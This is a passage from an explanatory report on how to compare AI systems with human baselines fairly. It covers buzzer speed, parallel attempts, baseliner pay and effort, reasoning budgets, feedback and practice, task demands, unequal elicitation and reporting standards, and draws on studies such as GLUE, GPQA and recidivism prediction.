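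In 2011, IBM's Watson won on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful champions. Contestants may buzz only after the host finishes reading the clue, and anyone who buzzes early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson received the clue as text and an electronic signal when the buzzers went live. If it was confident enough, it could then press its button within about a hundredth of a second. The human contestants either watched for a light or tried to anticipate the host's last syllable and risked the lockout.

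Good players know most of the answers, so who answers often depends on buzzer speed. Suppose three players each know 80% of the clues, independently of one another. If they are equally fast, each answers about 20 of 60 clues. If one always buzzes first when it knows the answer, it answers 48 and the other two answer about six each. Someone judging knowledge by the final scores would conclude that one player knew eight times as much as each of the others, although all three knew the same amount.

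Watson was handicapped too, because it couldn't hear the other players, and it once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given. The producers left out clues that relied on pictures or sound. Each side had advantages the other lacked, so the scores alone can't show who would have won a quiz without buzzers. Having all three contestants write down answers to the same clues would have settled that.

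### Whether to handicap the machine

Mowshowitz thinks parallel work should count because AI systems can run many processes at once in the real world. He finds this as fair as letting a person use many neurons. He adds that most of Tao's changes wouldn't help ordinary people, since nearly all high school students would still score zero on the IMO with extra time, teammates and a choice of answers. By the formula, even a hundred independent attempts would raise a student's chance from one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000. So a model still needs some real chance on each problem to earn a gold-medal score from parallel attempts.

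Tao and Riehl have the better argument about how likely a single attempt is to succeed. An 89% success rate could come from ten copies with a 20% chance each or from a thousand copies with a chance of about 0.2% each. Both systems would win the same medal, but the second is much worse at mathematics and makes up for it with many more attempts. Judging whether a system reasons as well as a student requires its score for a single attempt, or at least the number of attempts.

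The disagreement is mostly about which claim the contest should support. If the claim is about usefulness, or about the best each side can do, handicapping the machine would hide a real advantage. A company that needs a working program by Friday doesn't care whether one copy or a thousand wrote it, apart from the bill. But if the claim is about equal ability, limits on speed are part of a fair test of planning. If AlphaStar wins battles through superhuman clicking, its record is weak evidence of whether it plans as well as Komincz.

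It is often better to remove a limit from the people than to impose one on the machine. Organisers of a programming contest can let the programmers sleep instead of making the model simulate tiredness. Quiz players could write their answers instead of racing to a buzzer. In StarCraft, organisers could slow the game down for both sides. That would test planning more cleanly than capping the machine's actions, though it would no longer be the game the professionals had trained for.

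For parallel attempts, a limit on cost would be more useful than a ban, because it lets the machine use its real advantage of running several copies but counts each copy against its budget. Such a limit may no longer be much of a handicap. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports a gold-medal score on the 2026 problems for 12 cents, though a model graded the proofs. In the same test, a small Qwen model scored 16, equal to the median student, for about 23 cents. If these grades are right, ten attempts at the gold-medal price would cost $1.20, and an organiser who wanted to know how well one copy reasons would have to limit the number of attempts directly.

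## Effort and pay

Unlike contest entrants, most baseliners are paid by the hour and face no consequences for answering badly, so some of them will guess.

Suppose a person who tries gets a share *a* of the questions right, but guesses on a share *s* of them, with a chance *g* of guessing right. The expected score is

*(1 − s)a + sg*

Someone who would get 90% of yes/no questions right scores 86% after guessing on one in ten, and 80% after guessing on one in four. On four-option questions, where guesses succeed less often, the scores are about 84% and 74%. So it takes a lot of guessing to lower a score by ten points. To measure how many points people actually lose, researchers have paid some of them extra for right answers and compared their scores with those of people who got nothing extra.

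### Payment and IQ scores

*Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) pooled experiments on 2,008 people in 46 samples. Rewards raised IQ scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points. The gain was about 14 points in samples with below-average IQs and 4 points in the others. If these estimates were right, an unpaid human baseline could be far too low.

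The estimate has not held up, and Duckworth and colleagues retracted their paper in May 2025. One of the studies they pooled, published in 1978, had found that record albums, tickets to sporting events and portable radios raised children's scores. According to a 1987 government report, its author, the psychologist Stephen Breuning, had repeatedly fabricated results. A journal retracted the 1978 study in December 2024. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) reports that the effect in the pooled analysis remained significant without Breuning's data, but that all four of the paper's tests now pointed to publication bias, the tendency of striking results to get published more often than dull ones.

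After a correction for that bias, the estimate fell to 0.16 standard deviations, about 2.4 IQ points, and the margin of error included zero. In 2022, Bates and Gignac ran three randomised trials with 1,201 people in all and put the effect at about 2.5 points. Larger payments worked no better than smaller ones.

*Is trying harder enough?* goes further and argues that effort has no effect on scores. In two experiments, with 500 and 1,237 adults, half the participants could earn £2 by improving on their first score in a paper-folding puzzle test. The offer raised the effort they said they would make but didn't detectably raise their scores. However, the estimated effect of effort in the larger experiment was 0.27, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.62, which does not rule out a considerable benefit. Each test also lasted only three minutes, which gave people little time to get bored.

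In the same paper, the effort that 393 people reported after a test correlated .24 with their scores, but the effort they promised beforehand correlated only .03. People apparently judge their effort partly by how well they think they did, so a baseliner who scores low and reports little effort may have tried as hard as anyone.

### A surprise payment before a maths test

Pay had a clearer effect on a longer test. For *Measuring Success in Education* (2017), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave 447 students in the United States and 280 in Shanghai 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from the PISA school survey. Just before the test, some of the American students received an envelope containing 25 one-dollar bills and were told they would lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. Some of the Shanghai students got a similar offer in Chinese currency. The students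 didn't know about the money in advance, so it couldn't affect how they prepared.

The payment raised American scores by 1.4 to 1.6 questions, or about six percentage points. Shanghai scores rose by about a quarter of a question, which could easily be chance. Gneezy and colleagues added a fourth Shanghai school in the version they published in 2019 and reached the same conclusion.

Most of the American gain came late in the test. Many students stopped answering in the second half when they weren't paid, and paying them raised the share of later questions they attempted by about 10 percentage points. Paid students also got a larger share of their attempts right, so they weren't just guessing. Students near the national average gained the most. The weakest students attempted more questions too, but hardly improved, probably because they didn't know the mathematics.

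Payment therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it. The Hechinger Report notes that the Shanghai students still got almost twice as many questions right as the paid Americans. A human baseline based on unpaid Americans would have underestimated their ability, whereas the unpaid Shanghai students were already trying about as hard as they could.

Gneezy and colleagues also simulated the effect of the same gain on the 2012 PISA mathematics ranking, and the United States rose from 36th to 19th. But the simulation raises only the American scores. If Australian or French teenagers also try less hard on unpaid tests, paying everyone would move the United States up by less.

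### When pay helps and when it hurts

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied what people earned for doing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. They chose the studies informally, so the count is only a rough guide, but the individual experiments show why the effect varies so much:

| Task | Unpaid, or lower pay | Paid, or higher pay |
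|---|---|---|
| Recall items from a list of 28 accounting controls | 9.8 items | 12.0 items |
| Recognise the same items on a new list | 15.8 items | 16.3 items |
| Recall which word went with a number (1 cent or 5 cents) | 18% | 55% |
| Predict which students won honours | 66% | 63% |

Paying people helps when they can do better by concentrating or persisting, as in recalling a list or doing clerical work. It helps much less with recognition, which takes little effort. If that carries over to benchmarks, low pay should harm baselines with open-ended answers more than multiple-choice ones. The 37-point gap in the third row probably exaggerates the benefit of higher pay, because the same people saw both the higher-paid and lower-paid items and could save their attention for the ones worth five cents.

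In the last row, pay made people perform worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, who also ran the baseball experiment, gave participants a formula that was right 70% of the time. Those offered ten cents for each correct prediction were more likely to abandon the formula and rely on their own judgement. Payment can also slow people down on puzzles that need sudden insight, because they persist with the obvious approach.

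Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing a small payment for performance changed behaviour more often than raising a small payment to a large one. For a tester with a limited budget, this suggests offering everyone a modest bonus rather than a few people a big one. A bonus won't help people who lack the skill, as with the weakest American students, and it increases the temptation to ask a chatbot for the answer.

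### The crowd workers behind GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE is a set of nine language tests that researchers used to compare models in the late 2010s. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowd workers at an average of $17 an hour to get a human baseline. The workers first practised on 20 examples of a task, at $7.60 an hour, and had to get at least 65% right to continue. Five workers then answered each test question, and the majority answer counted. People scored 87.1, Google's BERT model 80.5 and the best model at the time 83.9.

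Majority voting offsets much of the effect of careless answers. Suppose each worker would get 90% of yes/no questions right, but guesses at random on one in five. Each worker's score falls from 90% to 82%. If their errors are independent, the accuracy of a five-worker majority falls only from 99% to 96%. A baseline that averages individual scores, as in the WiC test of word meanings, would fall by the full eight points.

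Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative, and the results on one of the nine tests show why. Their workers scored 66.4 at judging whether sentences are grammatical, one point above the best model's 65.4. Linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3, about six points above the model. The students presumably cared more about grammar than the workers did, but they also knew more about it, so the difference between the two groups doesn't measure effort alone.

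Better pay would probably not have helped much on the task where people did worst, which was judging whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The workers agreed with the answer key 80.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% for BERT. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman themselves struggled to write instructions that matched the labels. BERT's overall score fell from 80.5 to 68.5 when they trained it on only 500 examples of each task.

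The harder successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), paid its crowd workers $23.75 an hour and admitted only those who did at least as well as the median worker in training. But it took four of its ten human scores from earlier papers, which had paid less or didn't state what they had paid. The scores that Declerck and colleagues list for people and for the leading models of the time allow a rough check of their suspicion about low pay, using the best of five models on each task:

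| Task | Hourly pay | People | Best model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (questions on several sentences) | Not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 | 7.8 |
| WiC (word meanings) | Not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 | −2.3 |
| ReCoRD (filling gaps in news stories) | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 4.7 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 | 2.4 |
| Average of the other six | $23.75 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 0.2 |

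Where the pay is known, the models' lead shrinks as pay rises. This fits the suspicion but is weak evidence for it, since the tasks differ in many other ways. The six best-paid baselines also used only the better half of the workers, which would have raised the human scores even if everyone had tried equally hard.

Neither benchmark is much use for judging frontier models any more. By 2023, people ranked 23rd on GLUE's leaderboard and 8th on SuperGLUE's.

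### GPQA's specialists and non-specialists

GPQA, a science benchmark released in 2023, spent far more on its baseliners. Specialists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two other specialists in the same field then tried each question, as did three people with similar training in other fields, who could search the web.

The specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average. The non-specialists could earn large bonuses for right answers and spent more than 35 minutes on a typical question, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain any low scores among them.

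Even well-paid specialists make slips. On the full set of questions, they chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the remaining cases, they later described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as correct would raise the figure to 74%, so slips lowered their score by about nine points, one and a half times what the American students gained from being paid.

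Most published model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* lists three human scores for it: 81.2% for GPQA's own specialists, 69.7% for PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited later, and 21.9% for the non-specialists.

The last figure is below the 25% expected from guessing because of how the team chose the questions. It kept only those that at most one of the three non-specialists had got right, so their average could not have exceeded 33%, however hard they tried. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well a clever outsider with a web browser would do on new questions. Selection also favoured GPQA's specialists, because the team dropped questions they got wrong. OpenAI's experts had no part in choosing the questions, so their 69.7% is the better baseline.

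Models passed both specialist scores some time ago. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, at 95.5%, and the company has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

Lack of effort can't plausibly explain a 26-point lead over OpenAI's experts. By the formula above, experts capable of 95.5% would have had to guess on more than a third of the questions to score 69.7%. More time, reference books or a colleague to consult might have helped them more than a bigger bonus.

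### Paying for each solved puzzle

People who tested puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 earned extra for each one they solved. This rewards effort, but it also rewards giving up on hard puzzles. Suppose a solved puzzle pays $5. An easy one takes five minutes, while a hard one takes half an hour with an even chance of success. Half an hour then earns $30 on easy puzzles but only $2.50 on average on a hard one. Anyone who wants the money will skip the hard puzzle, much as METR's pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon long tasks.

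Skipping lowers the average score if skipped puzzles count as failures. It affects a pooled score much less, because a puzzle that most people skip still counts as solved if a couple of persistent people finish it.

For the original ARC benchmark, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists 77% for the average crowd worker and 98% for a panel. This 21-point gap is more than three times what payment added to the American students' scores. A tester who worries about pay but doesn't say which of these figures the model has to beat leaves out the larger uncertainty. On the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the leading model has since matched the human baseline with the help of an adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*.

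### The laboratory effect

Professionals often take care because a mistake could hurt someone, which is a stronger reason than money, but that reason is absent in a study. In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues compared how nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the clinic and in an experiment that included images they had already read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists were significantly better at deciding which women to call back in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there.

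The radiologists may have tried harder in the clinic, but there are other explanations. The experimental set contained a far higher share of cancers than a screening clinic sees, which can change how readily radiologists flag a possible cancer. The clinic's results could also look better than they were. Calling a woman back leads to the tests that confirm a cancer, so a cancer that the clinic missed may never have entered the records. The same problem makes bail decisions hard to score.

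If radiologists do worse in experiments than in clinics, a program that beats them by a few points in an experiment might only equal them in a clinic. The program gives the same answer for a stored mammogram whether or not a patient is waiting for it. Higher pay may not close the gap for radiologists, since a bonus doesn't fully replace being responsible for a patient. A tester can instead score the decisions doctors made on real patients, provided that someone followed up the patients they sent home.

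### A model's reasoning budget

A model's effort depends on the tester's settings rather than on pay. Most current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tester can turn this on or off, choose a level such as "high", or cap the number of tokens. The amount of reasoning allowed, called the reasoning budget, affects models' scores at least as much as pay affects people's.

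Vals AI tested several 2025 models on GPQA Diamond with and without extended reasoning. The costs below are upper limits, calculated by pricing every token at the output rate.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 79.6% | 1,960 | 5 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 85.9% | 10,490 | 26 cents |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 67.4% | 1,760 | 3 cents |
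| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 75.3% | 13,570 | 20 cents |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Off | 65.2% | 1,830 | 0.1 cents |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | On | 84.3% | 6,770 | 0.3 cents |

Claude Opus 4.5 scores below GPQA's own specialists (81.2%) with reasoning off and above them with it on. A tester could make the model look worse or better than the specialists by changing that one setting, just as a tester could make people look worse by paying them $3.60 an hour.

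Readers can't tell from a setting's name alone how much work the model did. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 6,300 tokens per question whether it was labeled "thinking" or "nonthinking", and scored five points higher when labeled "nonthinking". Using many tokens also doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI's small GPT OSS 20B used over 23,000 tokens per question and got 69% right, while Claude Opus 5 used 5,000 and got 93%.

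Reporting the model's cost beside the people's pay shows the resources each side had. At Vals AI's prices, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's answers cost at most 9 cents each, or about $18 for all 198 questions. A specialist earning $100 an hour who spent half an hour on each question would cost $9,900 for the full set. The person costs over 500 times as much and is still less accurate. On a test where the person was more accurate, the same figures would show that the tester could have given the model a far larger budget before its cost approached the person's.

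Cost is an imperfect measure of effort, though. If a company halves its prices, the same answer costs half as much although the model did the same work, so testers should report tokens as well. Pay is no better a measure of human effort, since the Shanghai students worked hard without pay. It helps to record how long people spent on each question and how many they left blank, which is how Gneezy and colleagues could tell that the unpaid Americans had given up early.

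## Instructions, practice and feedback before the test

A baseliner who tries hard can still do badly if nobody has explained the task or shown her an example of a right answer. Meehl thought that the two sides' past experience need not match, but Holt objected that clinicians never got to practise predicting the outcome they were asked about. Lewis Goldberg gave them that practice on thousands of cases.

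### Practice at reading personality tests

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes the task. Meehl had collected the test profiles of 861 patients from seven psychiatric hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each profile had 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists judged every profile. The task should have suited them, because psychologists believed that the meaning of each score depended on the others and that adding up the scores would therefore work badly.

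Goldberg's rule adds three of the scores and subtracts two:

*L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt*

If the total is 45 or more, the rule predicts that the patient is psychotic. A patient who scores 50, 70 and 75 on the first three scales and 65 and 70 on the last two has a total of 60, so the rule predicts psychosis.

The rule was right for 70% of the patients, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl recount. The average psychologist was right for 62% and the best for 67%. Calling every patient neurotic would have been right for 53%, which is 17 points below the rule and nine below the average psychologist.

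Goldberg then had judges practise on profiles with the correct diagnoses supplied. Some made up to 4,000 practice judgements, but the judges still did worse than the rule. Few professionals get that much practice with prompt feedback, so this result is a strong reply to Holt, at least for this task. Even judges who saw the rule's prediction for each patient did worse than the rule, because they sometimes overrode it.

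The correlations between predictions and diagnoses help explain where the psychologists lost ground:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | .14 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Formula imitating a typical psychologist | .31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | .35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Goldberg's rule | .44 |
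| Best weighting of all 11 scores for these patients | .46 |

Goldberg built each imitation by fitting an equation to one psychologist's ratings, without using any diagnoses. The equation weighs the scores roughly as that psychologist does, but it applies the same weights every time, whereas a psychologist can get tired or distracted. This consistency raised the typical correlation by .03, about a fifth of the gap between the psychologists and the rule. Most of the psychologists' disadvantage therefore came from how they weighed the scores, which practice with answers should have corrected.

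In three of the seven samples, the most accurate psychologist had a higher correlation than the rule, but the top scorer changed from sample to sample. With 29 psychologists judging as few as 42 patients, some would do very well by luck.

### Feedback on predictions of reoffending

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) seemed to show that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice could match COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

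The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. When 20 people voted on each defendant, the majority was right 67% of the time. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have cited the study to argue that such tools are no more accurate than lay people in court.

COMPAS had 137 pieces of information about each defendant, while the participants had only a few, such as age, sex, the charge and earlier offences. Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula using only two pieces of information did nearly as well as COMPAS, so having less information hardly handicapped the participants.

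After every prediction, the participants also learned whether it was right and how accurate they had been so far. This was an unusual advantage, because a judge might never learn what became of a defendant.

Critics first examined the quality of the predictions. Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, treated the share of participants who predicted a new crime as the crowd's probability. The crowd was overconfident by this measure, and statistical models gave more reliable probabilities. Asking yes/no questions may partly explain this result. If 20 people all think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer yes, and the measure will put the crowd's probability at 100%.

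Bansak also notes that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, and warns against relying on any one person. But each person judged only 50 defendants, so luck alone would produce a range of about 41% to 82% among 400 equally accurate people. The observed range is therefore weak evidence that some participants were much better than others.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) varied the conditions to find out which ones had helped people match algorithms. Their 645 online participants each judged 50 people and gave probabilities instead of yes/no answers. Participants earned about $25 an hour on average, including a bonus for accuracy, so low pay is unlikely to explain poor results.

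Chance decided who got feedback after each prediction. The researchers also used outcomes that were more or less common. For Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants, some participants predicted arrest for any crime and others arrest for a violent one. The table shows how often each side was right, counting a probability above 50% as a yes:

| | Any new arrest | Arrest for a violent crime |
|---|---|---|
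| Share of defendants arrested | 48% | 11% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Formula fitted by the researchers | 68% | 89% |

The first column reproduces the original finding, and feedback made little difference there. In the second column, feedback added 23 points. People without it predicted far too many violent crimes, even though the instructions repeatedly stated how rare such arrests were. Those who got feedback gradually said yes less often.

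That change can raise accuracy without making anyone better at telling defendants apart. Suppose 11 of 100 defendants will be arrested for a violent crime. Someone who picks out 41 people, including six of the 11, makes 35 false alarms and misses five people, so she is correct on 60 of the 100. If she becomes more cautious and picks out only 14, including four of the 11, she is correct on 83. But predicting that nobody will be arrested would make her correct on 89, which is as well as COMPAS did.

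Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well each side ranked people by risk. For this they turned to two other groups of offenders, for whom they had scores from a risk tool called the LSI-R. Some participants saw only age, sex and the number of past arrests. Others saw descriptions covering ten risk factors, including employment and drug use. With the short descriptions, people without feedback generally ranked offenders about as well as the statistical methods. With the long ones they fell behind. The next table shows what share of the eventual reoffenders each side placed in the riskier half, where a random ranking would place 50%:

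| Long descriptions | 29% rearrested | 9% sent back to prison |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 57% | 58% |
| LSI-R | 62% | 74% |
| Formula fitted by the researchers | 66% | 80% |

People improved little with the extra facts and the formula improved more, so giving both the same facts widened the gap between them. The facts did not make people perform worse, whereas interviews had done so for some of the students in the grade-prediction experiment.

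Feedback and description length were assigned at random, so their effects are fairly secure. The effect of an outcome's frequency is less certain, because violent crime may be harder to predict than crime in general for other reasons, and the two LSI-R groups came from different states and had different outcomes. Randomly giving people sets of cases with more or fewer reoffenders, all judged on the same outcome, would have tested this effect more directly.

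Feedback didn't put people and the formula on equal terms either. For people who received feedback, Lin and colleagues scored the last ten predictions, which came after 40 practice cases. The researchers had fitted their formula for the Broward County defendants to 6,214 other cases.

### When people had the training

Sometimes people are better prepared than the machine. Linguists study nested sentences such as "The dog the cat chased barked", in which a clause about the cat is inside a clause about the dog. Most readers get lost when another layer is added, as in "The dog the cat the boy fed chased barked".

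*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons of people and language models on sentences with nested clauses. Both did worse as the nesting deepened, but people stayed above chance while the accuracy of an older type of network collapsed. Even strong Transformers, the newer type of model behind today's chatbots, failed when related words were far apart.

The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in one such comparison had received training for the task, while the models were tested without any. When Lampinen gave models a short prompt with examples, they no longer did worse than people. Ying and colleagues cite this study to show that testers need to match conditions carefully.

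A few examples can't teach a model English grammar, so the models must already have learned how nested sentences work, and the prompt presumably clarified what the test required. Goldberg's judges still did worse than the rule after thousands of practice cases, so a misunderstanding of the task can't have been their main problem. A tester who sees a large improvement after a handful of examples should suspect that the score without examples measured confusion about the task.

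Testers may also overlook how badly people do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. A tester makes this mistake by assuming that every English speaker can follow deeply nested sentences and therefore testing only the model.

### Difficulties that are not part of the skill

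Firestone's distinction between competence and performance, introduced earlier with the babies who drop their toys, also applies here. Nested sentences are a standard example in linguistics. A listener who loses track of one may know the grammar but be unable to hold so many unfinished clauses in memory. Someone who can't understand a Mandarin sentence because they speak no Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

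Preparation can help testers distinguish an inability to learn a task from a lack of relevant training. When researchers showed image classifiers a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, most labeled it an elephant, while people labeled it a cat. Networks also labeled it a cat after Geirhos and colleagues trained them on pictures in which texture was no guide to the object. What had looked like a deep difference between human and machine vision came from the networks' earlier training, which had given them little reason to learn shapes even though they were able to.

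Making a test fairer doesn't always remove the difference in performance. Firestone recounts that researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language, in case only his vocal tract kept him from talking. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This makes it more likely that chimpanzees really lack the human capacity for language.

Firestone gives a similar example for machines. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance, although people find the task trivial and the networks could learn other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another. The networks were trained on the task and chose between the same two answers as people, so neither a lack of training nor a difference in answer options explains the failure. However,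 the networks date from the 2010s, so the result doesn't show what current models can do.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such incidental difficulties reduce language models' performance. Developmental psychologists call these difficulties task demands. For example, putting a sum into a story adds a demand for reading to a test of arithmetic. Using larger numbers doesn't count as a task demand, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

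The experiment used 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the demanding version of a grammar test, the researchers showed the model two sentences and asked which was "more grammatically correct". In the simpler version, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, without asking it a question. Another comparison used puzzles like this: a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? The model had to write the answer, $1.50, in the demanding version, but only had to give it a higher probability than the tempting answer, $3, in the simpler one.

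For tasks with right and wrong answers, Hu and Frank measured the "demand gap" in log odds. If a model gets a share *e* right in the easier format and *d* in the more demanding one, the gap is

*ln[e/(1 − e)] − ln[d/(1 − d)]*

Suppose a small model scores 60% in the less demanding format and 20% in the more demanding one, while a large model scores 90% and 80%. The gap in log-odds is about 1.8 for the small model and 0.8 for the large one, so the more demanding format hides more of the small model's ability.

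The real models mostly followed this pattern. Larger models had smaller gaps, and the difference was statistically significant in every area tested except one of the four, the kind of puzzle with the chair and the coat. The researchers also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed earlier in the easier formats than in the harder ones.

Part of the pattern in the puzzles may come from guessing. A model that guesses at random will pick the right answer from two options about half the time but will almost never write it unprompted, so weak models would have a large gap even if they had no hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% in both formats, but its result was only just significant (*p* = 0.046). The clearest evidence comes from predicting the last word of a passage, where the researchers compared the probability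 a model assigned to the correct word with and without a question in front of it.

If the gap keeps shrinking as models improve, awkward wording should matter less for the leading models of late 2026 than it did for these. Testers can't use the probability method on a model whose developer doesn't reveal its probabilities, and the method has no exact human equivalent. If testers read a model's probabilities but ask people to explain in words which sentence is grammatical, they remove a difficulty only for the model. Hu and Frank suggest that the closest low-demand test for people might be to time their reaction when they hear a word.

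### Unequal elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model or a person. A company testing its own model may spend weeks rewriting prompts, adding tools and building software around it, while baseliners get a page of instructions. Similarly, in the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, only GPT-4 working alone got a carefully tuned prompt.

Outsiders often make the opposite mistake and give the AI too little preparation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, examines how far published tests fall short of what models could do at the time, and divides the shortfall into three parts, caused by using an old model, a weaker version from the same family, or a poor configuration. If a university team carefully trains its baseliners but types each question into last year's free chatbot, it may find that people score higher without learning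 much about what AI can do.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose careful preparation raises people's average on a test from 70% to 80% and the model's from 65% to 85%:

| | Unprepared model (65%) | Prepared model (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared people (70%) | People lead by 5 | Model leads by 15 |
| Prepared people (80%) | People lead by 15 | Model leads by 5 |

A tester could report anything from a 15-point human lead to a 15-point model lead on the same questions. Even the two comparisons with equal preparation give different results, because the model gains more from preparation. A tester who runs all four comparisons can show how much the result depends on preparation and which side benefits.

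Each condition needs a separate group of people, because someone who has practised can't return to being unprepared. The tester should assign people to groups at random, as Lin's team did, so that the keener or more able ones don't all end up in the group that practises. The same model can take the test under every condition if each run starts afresh.

### A development set for both sides

Teams can also tune a model too closely to the test. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best score. If every prompt has a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 79% by luck. The boost would be smaller in practice, because the same model answering the same questions tends to repeat its errors. Even a smaller boost breaks Meehl's condition that a formula should gain nothing from chance patterns in the test cases.

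The usual remedy is a development set, a separate batch of similar questions. The developer uses those questions to choose the prompt and tools, then runs the model once on the real test with no further changes. A prompt that did well on the development set only by luck will do no better than the others on the real test.

The tester can use the same batch of development questions to prepare the baseliners. A few volunteers can try the questions first, so that the tester can see which ones they misread and rewrite the instructions before the baseliners start. Cowley and colleagues recommend such pilots, and advise against using members of the research team as baseliners because team members already have ideas about how to do the task. The baseliners can then practise on the development questions with the answers provided, just as the developer's prompt may include worked examples. Burnell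 and colleagues propose giving people any worked examples that the model receives.

Cowley and colleagues tried to prepare people and an image network equally in an experiment on learning from few examples. They used computer-generated objects that nobody could have seen before. The 134 participants saw five examples of each of five kinds of object and one example of a sixth, then sorted new pictures into the six kinds. Blurred reminders stayed available so that poor memory wouldn't lower the human scores. The network got the same examples.

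| Pictures to sort | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, five examples of that kind | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy, one example | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard, five examples | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard, one example | 70.4% | 36.7% |

With five examples of a kind, the network nearly matched people on easy pictures and did better than them on hard ones, but with only one example it did much worse than people. The experimenters would have missed this difference if they had tested only the kinds with five examples. They attribute the network's drop to how it handled the imbalance between the kinds with five examples and the kind with one, so a better method of comparing pictures might have reduced it.

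Giving both sides the same examples suits a matched comparison, but it doesn't necessarily prepare them equally well. Twenty worked examples may be enough for a model, while a person might want a week of practice and someone to ask about confusing cases. For a best-effort comparison, the tester could let each side keep preparing until its score on fresh development questions stops rising. One side might take an afternoon and the other a month. For a working-conditions comparison, new staff should get the training their employer would normally give them, and the model should get only the set-up work that the employer would pay for.

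## What current evaluations report about their human baselines

Many evaluators don't report what preparation people and models received, so readers can't judge whether it was comparable. For their 2025 audit of 115 human baselines, Wei and colleagues wrote a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline, based on the literature on measurement and AI evaluation.

A checklist applied to published studies can't always show whether researchers skipped a precaution or took it without reporting it. The effect on readers is much the same either way. If a paper reports a human average of 70% but not the time limit, readers can't tell whether people had two minutes per question or two hours.

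Evaluators often document the AI side just as poorly. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 reported results on 635 benchmarks. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or token limit. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Some claimed AI leads over people are 5% or less.

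### What the STREAM standard requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has 28 criteria, generally with a minimum and a stricter level for full credit. Three of them concern human baselines:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the tester recruited them, and any likely bias |
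| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | The margin of error, the reason for choosing that summary, and important differences from the AI test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | What motivated people, and how long they actually spent |

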